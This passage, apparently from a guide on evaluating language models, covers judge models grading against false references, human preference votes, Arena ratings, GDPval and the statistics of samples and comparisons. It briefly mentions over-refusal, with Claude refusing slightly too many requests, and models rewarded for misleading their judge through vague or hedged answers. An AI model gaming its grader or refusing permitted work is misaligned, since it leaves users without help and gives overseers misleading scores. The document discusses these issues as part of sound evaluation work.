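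### Applying a key and finding the truth

Whether a judge model should override a false reference depends on what its verdicts are for. If its job is to apply an answer key, it should accept whatever matches the key. If its job is to find out which answers are true, it should accept "Shere Khan" whatever the reference says. *Judging Against the Reference* scores only the first job, but its detailed results also show how the models did at the second. These are the results for random false references on SciQ:

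| Judge model | Accepted the true answer | Accepted the answer matching the false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect at applying the key | 0% | 100% |
| Perfect at finding the truth | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 76.0% | 92.7% |

GPT-4o didn't consistently judge answers by either their truth or their agreement with the reference. It rejected false answers that matched the reference, presumably because they were false, but it also rejected true answers, presumably because they didn't match. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B accepted most answers of both kinds. Only GPT-5 consistently applied one criterion, the one in the instructions.

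There are good reasons for a judge model to apply the answer key strictly. The reference may be more recent than the judge model's training data, or a dataset may use invented facts on purpose. Correcting a false reference and regrading every model is also much harder if the judge model has overridden some references and nobody knows which.

Applying the reference strictly can also lead a judge model to reject correct answers when the reference is wrong, as happened when judge models followed a false solution and gave correct physics answers almost no marks. As with human readers, it helps if the judge model records any doubt about the reference separately from its verdict. One can test a particular judge model by planting some false references among the true ones and seeing which answers it accepts.

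### Comparisons with expert graders

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study, compared 54 judge models with trained human graders on 1,994 answers, mostly to questions about facts in documents. Three graders with relevant expertise scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against the reference. Each judge model graded every answer twice, with the order of the reference and candidate swapped, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

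The researchers first checked whether each judge model's scores correlated with the human average. But a model that scored every answer 0.3 lower than people did would correlate perfectly with them and rarely agree with them, so the researchers also measured agreement using kappa. The human graders' average kappa with each other was 0.801. By the researchers' criterion, 27 of the 54 judge models agreed with people at least about as well as people agreed with each other. Mixtral-8x22B had the highest kappa, 0.813. The range that counted as human came from only three pairs of people, so a model near its edge could easily have been classified differently.

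Legal essays are harder to grade because the reader must also judge the reasoning. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had three Thai bar examiners and 26 judge models score 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. Each grader had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's essay.

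The examiners had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions, and so did a panel of three leading judge models. On the five answers to the third question, the examiners' alpha was −0.34, which means they agreed less than would be expected by chance.

The examiners disagreed about three answers to a question on when a company director's actions bind the company. The candidates reached the right conclusion but didn't cite Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the case. The regulation doesn't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

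Of the 26 judge models, 22 gave average scores between 5 and 8, close to those of the two more lenient examiners. Three gave averages between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came near the strict examiner's scores, and it did not stay consistently in that examiner's range.

Three answers and one strict examiner are too little evidence to conclude that judge models generally miss minority views among experts. The strict examiner may also have been unusually harsh. But the case shows how agreement between judge models can mislead. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 among the three leading judge models and 0.36 among the examiners. Someone who saw only the judge models' alpha would think the grading was settled. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also point out that choosing the judge model that agrees best with the average examiner tends to exclude models that grade like the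 minority.

### Answers that still need a person

A person should read the answers on which judge models disagree. To build a harder version of their test, Yan and colleagues had five strong judge models grade a large number of answers and picked out those on which the models split three to two. Human annotators then labelled a selection, leaving 1,000 answers, of which 29% were correct. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on these, barely above the 70.9% that rejecting every answer would score. Even the best judge models, at 87.9%, were wrong on about one answer in eight.

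Some answer formats also lead to wrong verdicts on ordinary questions. In the main test, GPT-4o's verdicts were right for 97% of whole numbers, but only 87% of answers with several numbers, 85% of formulas and 78% of equations. Judge models sometimes rejected a correct list of values because the order was different, or a correct expression because it wasn't simplified. Math-Verify isn't a safe replacement, since it was right on only 76% of the mathematical expressions. If Math-Verify and the judge model give different verdicts on an expression, someone who knows the mathematics should check it.

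Where the rules don't settle the verdict, as with the missing legal citation, experts need to decide on a rule before anyone counts the results. If they can't agree, reporting both readings is more informative than letting a judge model choose one. For translations and summaries, Chandak and colleagues say matching against a reference is the wrong method and suggest judge models with rubrics instead. People still need to check those verdicts, particularly when two outputs are close in quality.

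People should also check a sample of the accepted answers when a model would be rewarded for misleading its judge. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether vague answers, or answers that list several possibilities, could mislead a judge model that has the reference answer.

A person also has to decide which references to use for an ambiguous question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) graded answers to real Google searches, over half of which had more than one meaning. A small manual check found that 97% of the judge model's verdicts were right, but the scores still depended on which references were used. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 59.1% when an answer had to match one randomly chosen meaning, and 75.6% when it could match any of them.

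## Comparison with human preference ratings

A request for a wedding speech has too many good answers to list as references. For tasks like this, researchers often collect preference ratings instead. The best-known public collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in spring 2023 and had gathered over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how the voting works. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of the answers, calling a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site chooses which models to pair and reveals their names only after the vote.

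### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Its original purpose was to rank sports teams, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). On Arena, each language model is a player and each vote is the result of a match. Every player has a strength, u, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

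P(A beats B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B)

A program looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose A wins 75% of its votes against B, and B wins two-thirds of its votes against C. A is then three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C. The formula predicts that A would win 6/7 of votes against C, or about 86%, even if nobody has compared them. This lets people rank many models without testing every pair. But each model has only one strength, so the formula can't represent a case where A is better than C at code and worse at poetry.

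Leaderboards usually convert strengths to ratings, R, on the Elo scale from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a ranking of models on work tasks, rates Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866 and the older Claude Opus 5 at 1730. On the usual scale, this 136-point gap means Opus 5.5 should win about 69% of comparisons between them (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.34))). Opus 5.5 leads Meta's Muse Wonder Full by only 9 points, which corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons. The ratings of these two models are each uncertain by about 25 points either way, so their order is unsettled.

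Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the predicted probability that people prefer one model's answer to another's. A rating therefore measures only how a model compares with the others, and a model can rank first even if most of its answers are poor.

Arena's "both are bad" button lets voters report that neither answer is acceptable, but their standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that people compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

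The most likely reason for the rise is that people expected more as better models appeared. The rise also occurred among repeat voters, whom the researchers tracked by IP address. It remained after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language and difficulty, though they didn't have the prompt text and could have missed some changes. So scores that people give to single answers may not be comparable across years. Match rates don't have this problem if the references and grading rules stay the same.

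Companies can also affect a ranking by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticises private testing on Arena, which let some companies try several versions of a model and publish only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and chance moves each rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Publishing only the best of several results would inflate a match rate too.

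### When the preferred answer has the mistake

Take the question "Can the body dissolve a blood clot by itself?", with the reference answer "Yes, with an enzyme called plasmin". Here are two invented answers:

- **Answer A:** Yes, the enzyme plasmin dissolves it.
- **Answer B:** Yes. As the blood vessel heals, an enzyme called plasmin cuts up the mesh of protein that holds the clot together. This can take days or, for a large clot, months. A clot deep in the leg can break loose and travel to the lungs, so a swollen, painful leg needs urgent attention. Doctors usually prescribe blood thinners, which dissolve the clot.

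The last statement in B is false. Blood thinners stop a clot from growing and help prevent new ones, but the body's own plasmin dissolves the clot. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* reports that an expert found the same mistake in a real answer.

| Reader | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Has the reference and grades only the direct answer | Both match |
| Has the reference, rejects false additions and knows about blood thinners | Only A matches |
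| Has no reference and doesn't know about blood thinners | Prefers B |
| Has no reference and knows about blood thinners | Could prefer either |

The second and third readers disagree because they are answering different questions. The third reader has good reasons to prefer B, which explains how the process works, how long it takes and when to see a doctor. None of this is in the reference, so A can get full marks without it. But votes for B, however many, wouldn't reveal the mistake about blood thinners.

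*Style Over Substance* reports a similar result for answers with deliberate flaws. People and judge models rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

### Errors that raters overlook

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different kinds of error affect people's ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written either by one of four models of the time or by people. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error, and another group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

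A second experiment suggests that raters often miss factual errors, rather than noticing and forgiving them. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models write in a cautious or an authoritative tone. Crowd workers then looked for factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

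| Tone | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 outputs per tone, so the differences they found between tones could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the gap between the two groups on authoritative answers is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

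People also gave higher quality ratings to answers that other people had rated as more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't prove that confidence raised the ratings. The hidden instructions are a better test, and they had a smaller effect. Authoritative answers got slightly higher ratings than ordinary ones, while cautious answers got the lowest, partly because 24% of them were refusals.

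In the first experiment, people who rated only quality gave the human-written references the third-highest scores of the five sources. People who had also been marking errors gave them the lowest, by 0.01 points. Hosking and colleagues write that the references got the lowest quality scores, but this was true only in the second group. Crowd workers also marked factual errors in 8.3% of the references, a higher share than for any model.

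### Correcting for length and style

Raters in the same study preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. Judge models can have the same preference. AlpacaEval, an automatic test, uses a judge model to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and developers could raise their model's win rate by making its answers longer.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for answer length, which *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. A logistic regression, a formula for predicting probabilities, estimates the chance of a win from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the formula's prediction for answers of equal length. For example, a model that wins 60% of comparisons has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the regression estimates that extra length multiplied those odds by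 1.3, the corrected odds are 1.5 / 1.3, or about 1.15 to 1, which is a win rate of about 54%.

Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge model favored longer answers more than Arena's voters did. If the voters had favored them just as much, removing the effect of length should have made the two rankings less alike.

The requested answer length could still influence the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the same model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length requested. The paper's remedy is to state the desired length in the prompt, since it is often unclear how long a good answer should be.

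Arena made a similar correction for its human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when the organisers controlled for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. They wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude ranked lower than many people expected. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a researcher who read individual comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. A style correction should reduce the advantage from lists but leave the penalty for refusals, which make a model less useful.

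*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers, in which case the correction would remove some credit that a model deserves. The same is true of length, because a complete explanation often takes more words. In the blood clot example, the warning about a swollen leg makes B both longer and more useful.

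The same problem appears in more recent studies and tests. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of the qualities they were supposed to reflect. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "length-adjusted" score on HealthBench Professional, a health benchmark graded by a judge model.

### Experts who explain their choices

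A vote doesn't show why someone preferred an answer. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields, from biology to law, to compare long answers to Reddit questions and explain each choice in a paragraph. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and made 260 comparisons. In some pairs people wrote both answers, and in others one came from GPT-3, a model from 2022 or earlier.

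The experts preferred GPT-3's answer to a popular human one in 62% of comparisons, averaged over the fields. The figure was 90% in economics and in law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were much longer than in other fields. Each field had one to three experts and at most 20 questions of this type, so these figures are rough estimates. Agreement among the experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues don't regard the disagreements as mistakes, because experts can reasonably differ on how much completeness matters compared with clarity.

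They then analysed 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 from the crowd workers who had compared answers for OpenAI's WebGPT. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the crowd workers'. Crowd workers more often chose an answer because it was concise or specific, which is easier to judge without knowing the subject. The two groups saw different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Both groups most often chose an answer because it was easy to understand, a quality that comparison with a reference usually leaves out.

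Experts can also reward an answer for a doubtful addition. When comparing answers about why people go bald on the top of the head but keep hair on the sides, one expert preferred GPT-3's because it gave both a hormonal and an environmental cause, while the human answer gave only one theory. The environmental cause, that the sides get less sun, is doubtful. The same expert wrote that baldness is due to genes and that neither answer mentioned them. The written explanation lets readers question the expert's choice, which a vote alone would not.

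### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

Preference ratings can also include a kind of reference answer when one of the two answers is a professional's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, used this design. People with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations, each with the document, spreadsheet, presentation or other work that a professional had produced for it. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results cover 220 of them.

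Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the professional's:

1. The grader receives the request and any files that came with it.
2. The grader sees two or more unlabelled pieces of work and ranks them, with ties allowed.
3. The grader explains the ranking.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model did each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of them.

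Graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who disliked or admired AI could have let that affect their ratings.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. A tie against a win therefore counts as half an agreement. By this measure, agreement between two graders of the same work was 71%. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, graders who chose at random would reach 50%, and 71% would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.42. Agreement between the graders and a judge model built on GPT-5 was 66%, and it was lower on work by capable OpenAI models.

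Presentation seems to have affected the results. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 45% to 48% of comparisons for PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, but only 14% for plain text. The tasks also differ between formats, which could explain some of the gap. In a more direct test, a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and bad formatting raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The prompt removed the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, but it may also have made the content more accurate.

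By April 2026 the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI left GDPval out of the results it published with GPT-6 Astra that September. The ranking by Artificial Analysis uses GDPval's tasks and includes models from November 2026, but it compares models only with one another, so its ratings don't show how often the models beat professionals.

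### Why a win rate is not a match rate

A match rate treats the reference as the right answer. A win rate treats it as a competitor, so the same model can get very different scores:

| What the model does on every task | Match rate | Wins | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the reference exactly | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Produces better work in a different way | Possibly 0% | 100% | 100% |
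| Makes a smaller mistake than the reference | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows why it matters whether ties are included. A figure of 84.9% for wins or ties could mean 80% wins and 4.9% ties, or 50% wins and 34.9% ties. Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, notes that GDPval's public leaderboard reports results both with and without ties counted.

A win rate also depends on how good the competing human work is. An unchanged model would win less often if OpenAI replaced its professionals with better ones, and with weaker ones it could win most comparisons without producing anything a client would accept. Some translation systems already produce better translations than the human references, so beating those references no longer shows that a translation is as good as the best human work.

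Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's. The experts judged it acceptable but weaker in nearly half of their ratings, and better than the professional's in another 23%. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic.

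This distinction affects Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate of how much time GPT-5 could save. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. They assumed that the professional would redo every task that the model didn't win. GPT-5 won 39%, so the average task would take about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without it. But if 29% of the other 61% was bad or catastrophic, the professional would have to redo only about 18% of the tasks, and the average would be about 185 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast. The second estimate assumes that all the winning work was usable, and neither accounts for the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

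A fixed standard can give a less favourable result than a comparison with people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for employees. This doesn't contradict the high GDPval scores, because the tasks and models were different. GDPval's prompts also supply context an employee would often have to find. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut that context, GPT-5 did worse.

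### Which method suits which task

References work best when qualified people would accept the same answer, as with a date, a quantity or the result of a calculation. For such questions, asking people which of two answers they prefer would add nothing. Once the references exist, a judge model can grade thousands of answers by the same rules, and someone can check each answer that doesn't match its reference.

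Preference ratings are better than comparison with a reference answer when the reader's reaction is a large part of what makes an answer good, as with a speech, a letter of condolence or an explanation for a beginner. They don't require anyone to write a reference, and an unexpected answer can still be preferred. The raters should resemble the people who will use the answers. For example, a patient is a better judge than a doctor of whether an explanation of blood clots is clear, although the doctor can judge whether it is accurate.

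Comparison with a professional's work suits long tasks that have many acceptable results, such as writing a financial report or a legal memo. It is expensive, and only people in the occupation can do it well. Since they have already spent an hour on the comparison, also asking them whether each piece is fit to use takes little extra effort.

Many answers need more than one method. For the two answers about blood clots, patients could choose the clearer one while a pharmacist marks any false statements, with neither seeing the other's verdicts. If there is time for only one overall rating, raters should check the facts first. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, quality ratings reflected errors more closely when they came from people who had just looked for those errors.

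## From the examples read to claims about the model

Comparing a candidate answer with a reference answer gives a verdict on that one answer, but most people who do it want to know about the model. Gemma 3 27B's answer to the nitrogen question, for example, left out the entropy of the surroundings. People might draw any of these conclusions from it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Gemma can make this mistake | This one answer |
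| Gemma makes it in about a fifth of such problems | A random sample of such problems, with every verdict counted |
| Gemma makes it more often than another model | Both models' answers, preferably to the same problems |

The one answer is enough to support the claim in the top row, if the reference answer and the verdict are right. It also disproves the claim that Gemma never makes the mistake. But it doesn't show how often Gemma makes it. Most models generate text partly at random, so Gemma might answer the same question correctly on the next attempt.

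How much a single success proves depends on how easily luck could explain it. Random guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. Nobody could guess a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, so GPT-5.6 Sol's proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability, although it doesn't show how often the model would succeed on other open problems.

### How people choose the examples they show

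OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 with samples of its writing. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledged that they had chosen the samples by hand, which they called "meta-cherry-picking", but they believed the samples were fairly representative. They wrote that getting a good sample took "a few tries". About half of the attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on highly technical ones.

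The best-known sample is a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI's researchers generated ten versions and picked this one, which still describes the unicorns as "four-horned".

If each attempt has a probability p of being good, the chance of getting at least one good result in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of getting at least one good story in ten attempts is 99.9% if half of all attempts are good, 65% if one in ten is good, and about 10% if one in a hundred is good. The unicorn story shows that GPT-2 could write a good story, but puts only a loose limit on how often it could do so. Without the number of attempts, we couldn't calculate even this, because the story could have been the best of ten or the best of ten thousand.

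The researchers also published continuations of randomly chosen web pages without picking the best ones. In one, GPT-2 continued a text about American Civil War soldiers by describing a captain who was born in 1829 "during the Revolution" and joined the army in 1836, when he would have been about seven. Someone choosing samples by hand would probably have left this one out.

Examples chosen by a rule can mislead as much as hand-picked ones if readers overlook the rule. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" lists the 30 answers to Google queries in which GPT-2 was most confident, and marks 22 of them (73%) correct. On the whole question set, GPT-2 answered only 4.1% correctly by exact match. The list was a reasonable way to show that GPT-2's confidence was informative, but anyone who took it for a typical sample would have overestimated the model's accuracy about eighteenfold.

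### What a random draw changes

A random draw prevents people from favouring answers that suit their argument. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) drew 1,497 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions at random, in proportion to the size of each of its 14 subjects. The draw used a fixed seed, a number that determines a program's random choices, so others can repeat it.

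A researcher who publishes a random seed may have tried others. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and someone draws 20 random samples of 30 answers and publishes the best. On average, about 85% of the answers in that sample will be correct. To prevent this, researchers can announce the seed, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing answers before they see any results. However, a sample announced in advance can still be unrepresentative, for example if it consists of ten easy questions.

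A random sample represents only the set it came from. Kamalloo and colleagues drew their 301 questions from 3,610 Google queries, so their results apply to queries of that kind and not to, say, legal essays. Even for those queries, chance affected the result. They also report exact-match accuracy on the full set, which shows by how much:

| System | All 3,610 questions | Random 301 |
|---|---|---|
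| R2-D2 | 52.4% | 52.8% |
| EMDR² | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| DPR | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| InstructGPT (few-shot) | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| InstructGPT (zero-shot) | 14.6% | 12.6% |

DPR scored five points higher on the sample than on the full set. R2-D2 led EMDR² on the full set but trailed it on the sample. Ten of the twelve systems scored higher on the sample, so the sampled questions were probably a little easier than average for most systems.

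### The margin around a rate

Suppose a reader finds no errors in 30 randomly chosen answers. If the model's true error rate is π, the chance of this is (1 − π)³⁰. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this chance equal to a small number α, usually 5%, and solves for the highest rate that is still plausible:

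π = 1 − α^(1/n) = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

A model that makes an error in nearly one answer in ten could therefore produce 30 correct answers in a row without extraordinary luck. The rule of three gives a quick approximation of the limit, 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. A reader would need 299 answers without an error to conclude that the error rate is below 1%.

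The same paper advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. Likewise, if a reader notices only half of the errors in model answers, finding none in 30 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 19%.

When a sample contains both correct and incorrect answers, the usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, then:

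standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. Over many repeated draws, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the larger set. The human judges scored few-shot InstructGPT at 75.8% on 301 questions. The standard error is 2.47 points, which gives a margin of 4.8 points and an interval from 71.0% to 80.6%.

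This formula fails on small samples. If all 30 answers are correct, the standard error is zero, which would imply that the model never makes a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval instead, which contains every accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result, where the standard error is calculated from that accuracy rather than from the sample.

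| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 correct | 32% to 68% | 33% to 67% |
| 27 of 30 correct | 79% to 101% | 74% to 97% |
| 30 of 30 correct | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 75.8% of 301 correct | 71.0% to 80.6% | 70.7% to 80.3% |

The two methods nearly agree for a few hundred questions. For 30 correct answers, the Wilson interval allows an error rate of up to about 11%, slightly more than the 9.5% above, because it is two-sided.

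The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without a correction for this. On DROP, a reading test, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same arithmetic problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, DROP's questions gave about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions would have.

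Asking the same questions again reduces the uncertainty in a model's average score less than adding new questions does. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second answer to each question reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

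None of these margins accounts for grading mistakes. If 5% of the references are false, a larger sample will give a more precise estimate of the distorted score.

### Comparing two models

Few-shot InstructGPT's 75.8% was 2.7 points ahead of the 73.1% that FiD-KD and EMDR² each scored. To find out whether chance could explain such a lead, one needs the margin around the difference. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be:

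√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(2.47² + 2.56²) = 3.55 points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or 7.0 points. InstructGPT's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4 points lower than FiD-KD's to about 10 points higher. A Bayesian calculation of the kind Bowyer and colleagues recommend, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, gives a 77% probability that InstructGPT is more accurate. This is some evidence for InstructGPT's lead, but not enough to establish it.

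The systems actually answered the same questions, which makes a more precise comparison possible. If the sample contains unusually easy questions, both scores rise and the difference changes little. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question and then averaging. The standard error becomes:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions. It is high if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin around InstructGPT's lead falls from 7.0 points to 4.9. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.85 for a lead of 2.7 points to be larger than its margin.

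Two invented sets of results show why the totals are not enough. In both, model A gets 228 of 301 questions right and model B gets 220.

| | Only A correct | Only B correct | Both correct or both wrong | A's lead, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that mostly agree | 10 | 2 | 289 | 2.7 ± 2.2 | 0.04 |
| Models that often disagree | 48 | 40 | 213 | 2.7 ± 6.1 | 0.46 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. The test ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If the models are equally good, which of them got each remaining question right is like a coin toss. Twelve tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2, in either direction, about 4% of the time, and 88 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 48 to 40 nearly half the time.

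The comparison between InstructGPT and FiD-KD probably resembles the lower row. InstructGPT answered from memory and FiD-KD used passages from Wikipedia, so they probably failed on different questions. Kamalloo and colleagues released their data, so anyone can count the questions that only one model got right.

The coin-toss calculation also requires the items to be independent. *MameLoshnLM* applied it to individual words in a task where the model had to find each word's dictionary form. A model may get words from the same sentence right or wrong together, in which case the p-values would be too small.

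### How many questions and how many models

The same reasoning gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference. By Miller's formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about:

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. When each verdict is either right or wrong and the models have similar accuracy, V is roughly the share of questions that only one model gets right. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 870 questions if that share is 10%, and about 3,500 if it is 40%.

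Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Under those assumptions V should be 1/12, not the 1/9 Miller uses, which reduces the answer to about 730 questions. The calculation also assumes that researchers know each model's exact probability of success on every question. If they instead have one right-or-wrong answer per question from each model, V is 5/12 and they need about 3,600 questions. For many comparisons, 1,000 questions would therefore be too few.

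Comparing more models creates more opportunities for a false finding. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models from 2023 and early 2024, whose accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%, far below that of current models. Of the 15 possible pairs, five differed at the 5% level in the paired test. Only three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The simplest such correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, which gives 0.33% here. Of the three differences that remain significant after this correction, the one between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B had a p-value of 0.34% under another defensible method, just above the threshold. A ranking that depends on that choice of method is unreliable.

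Pairing made little difference to these results. It reduced the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and five pairs of models differed with or without pairing. The models answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly, on a test with up to ten options. Many of the correct answers may have been guesses, and two models rarely guess right on the same questions.

Kamalloo and colleagues tested 12 systems, which form 66 pairs. If all 12 had been equally good, about three pairs would still have differed at the 5% level by chance. The top system in such a ranking was probably also somewhat lucky, so its lead will tend to shrink on new questions.

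### Memorised answers

A model can match a reference because its training data contained the question and its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes this from a milder problem, in which the model has seen many similar questions but not the ones in the test. A model that has seen 10,000 school arithmetic problems may be able to answer another by completing a familiar pattern, while a model that has seen only three may have to reason through it.

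Developers can look for test questions in their training data. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-2's training text for runs of eight words that also occurred in several test sets. They found an average overlap of 3.2%, much of it common phrases. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, excluding every overlapping example lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

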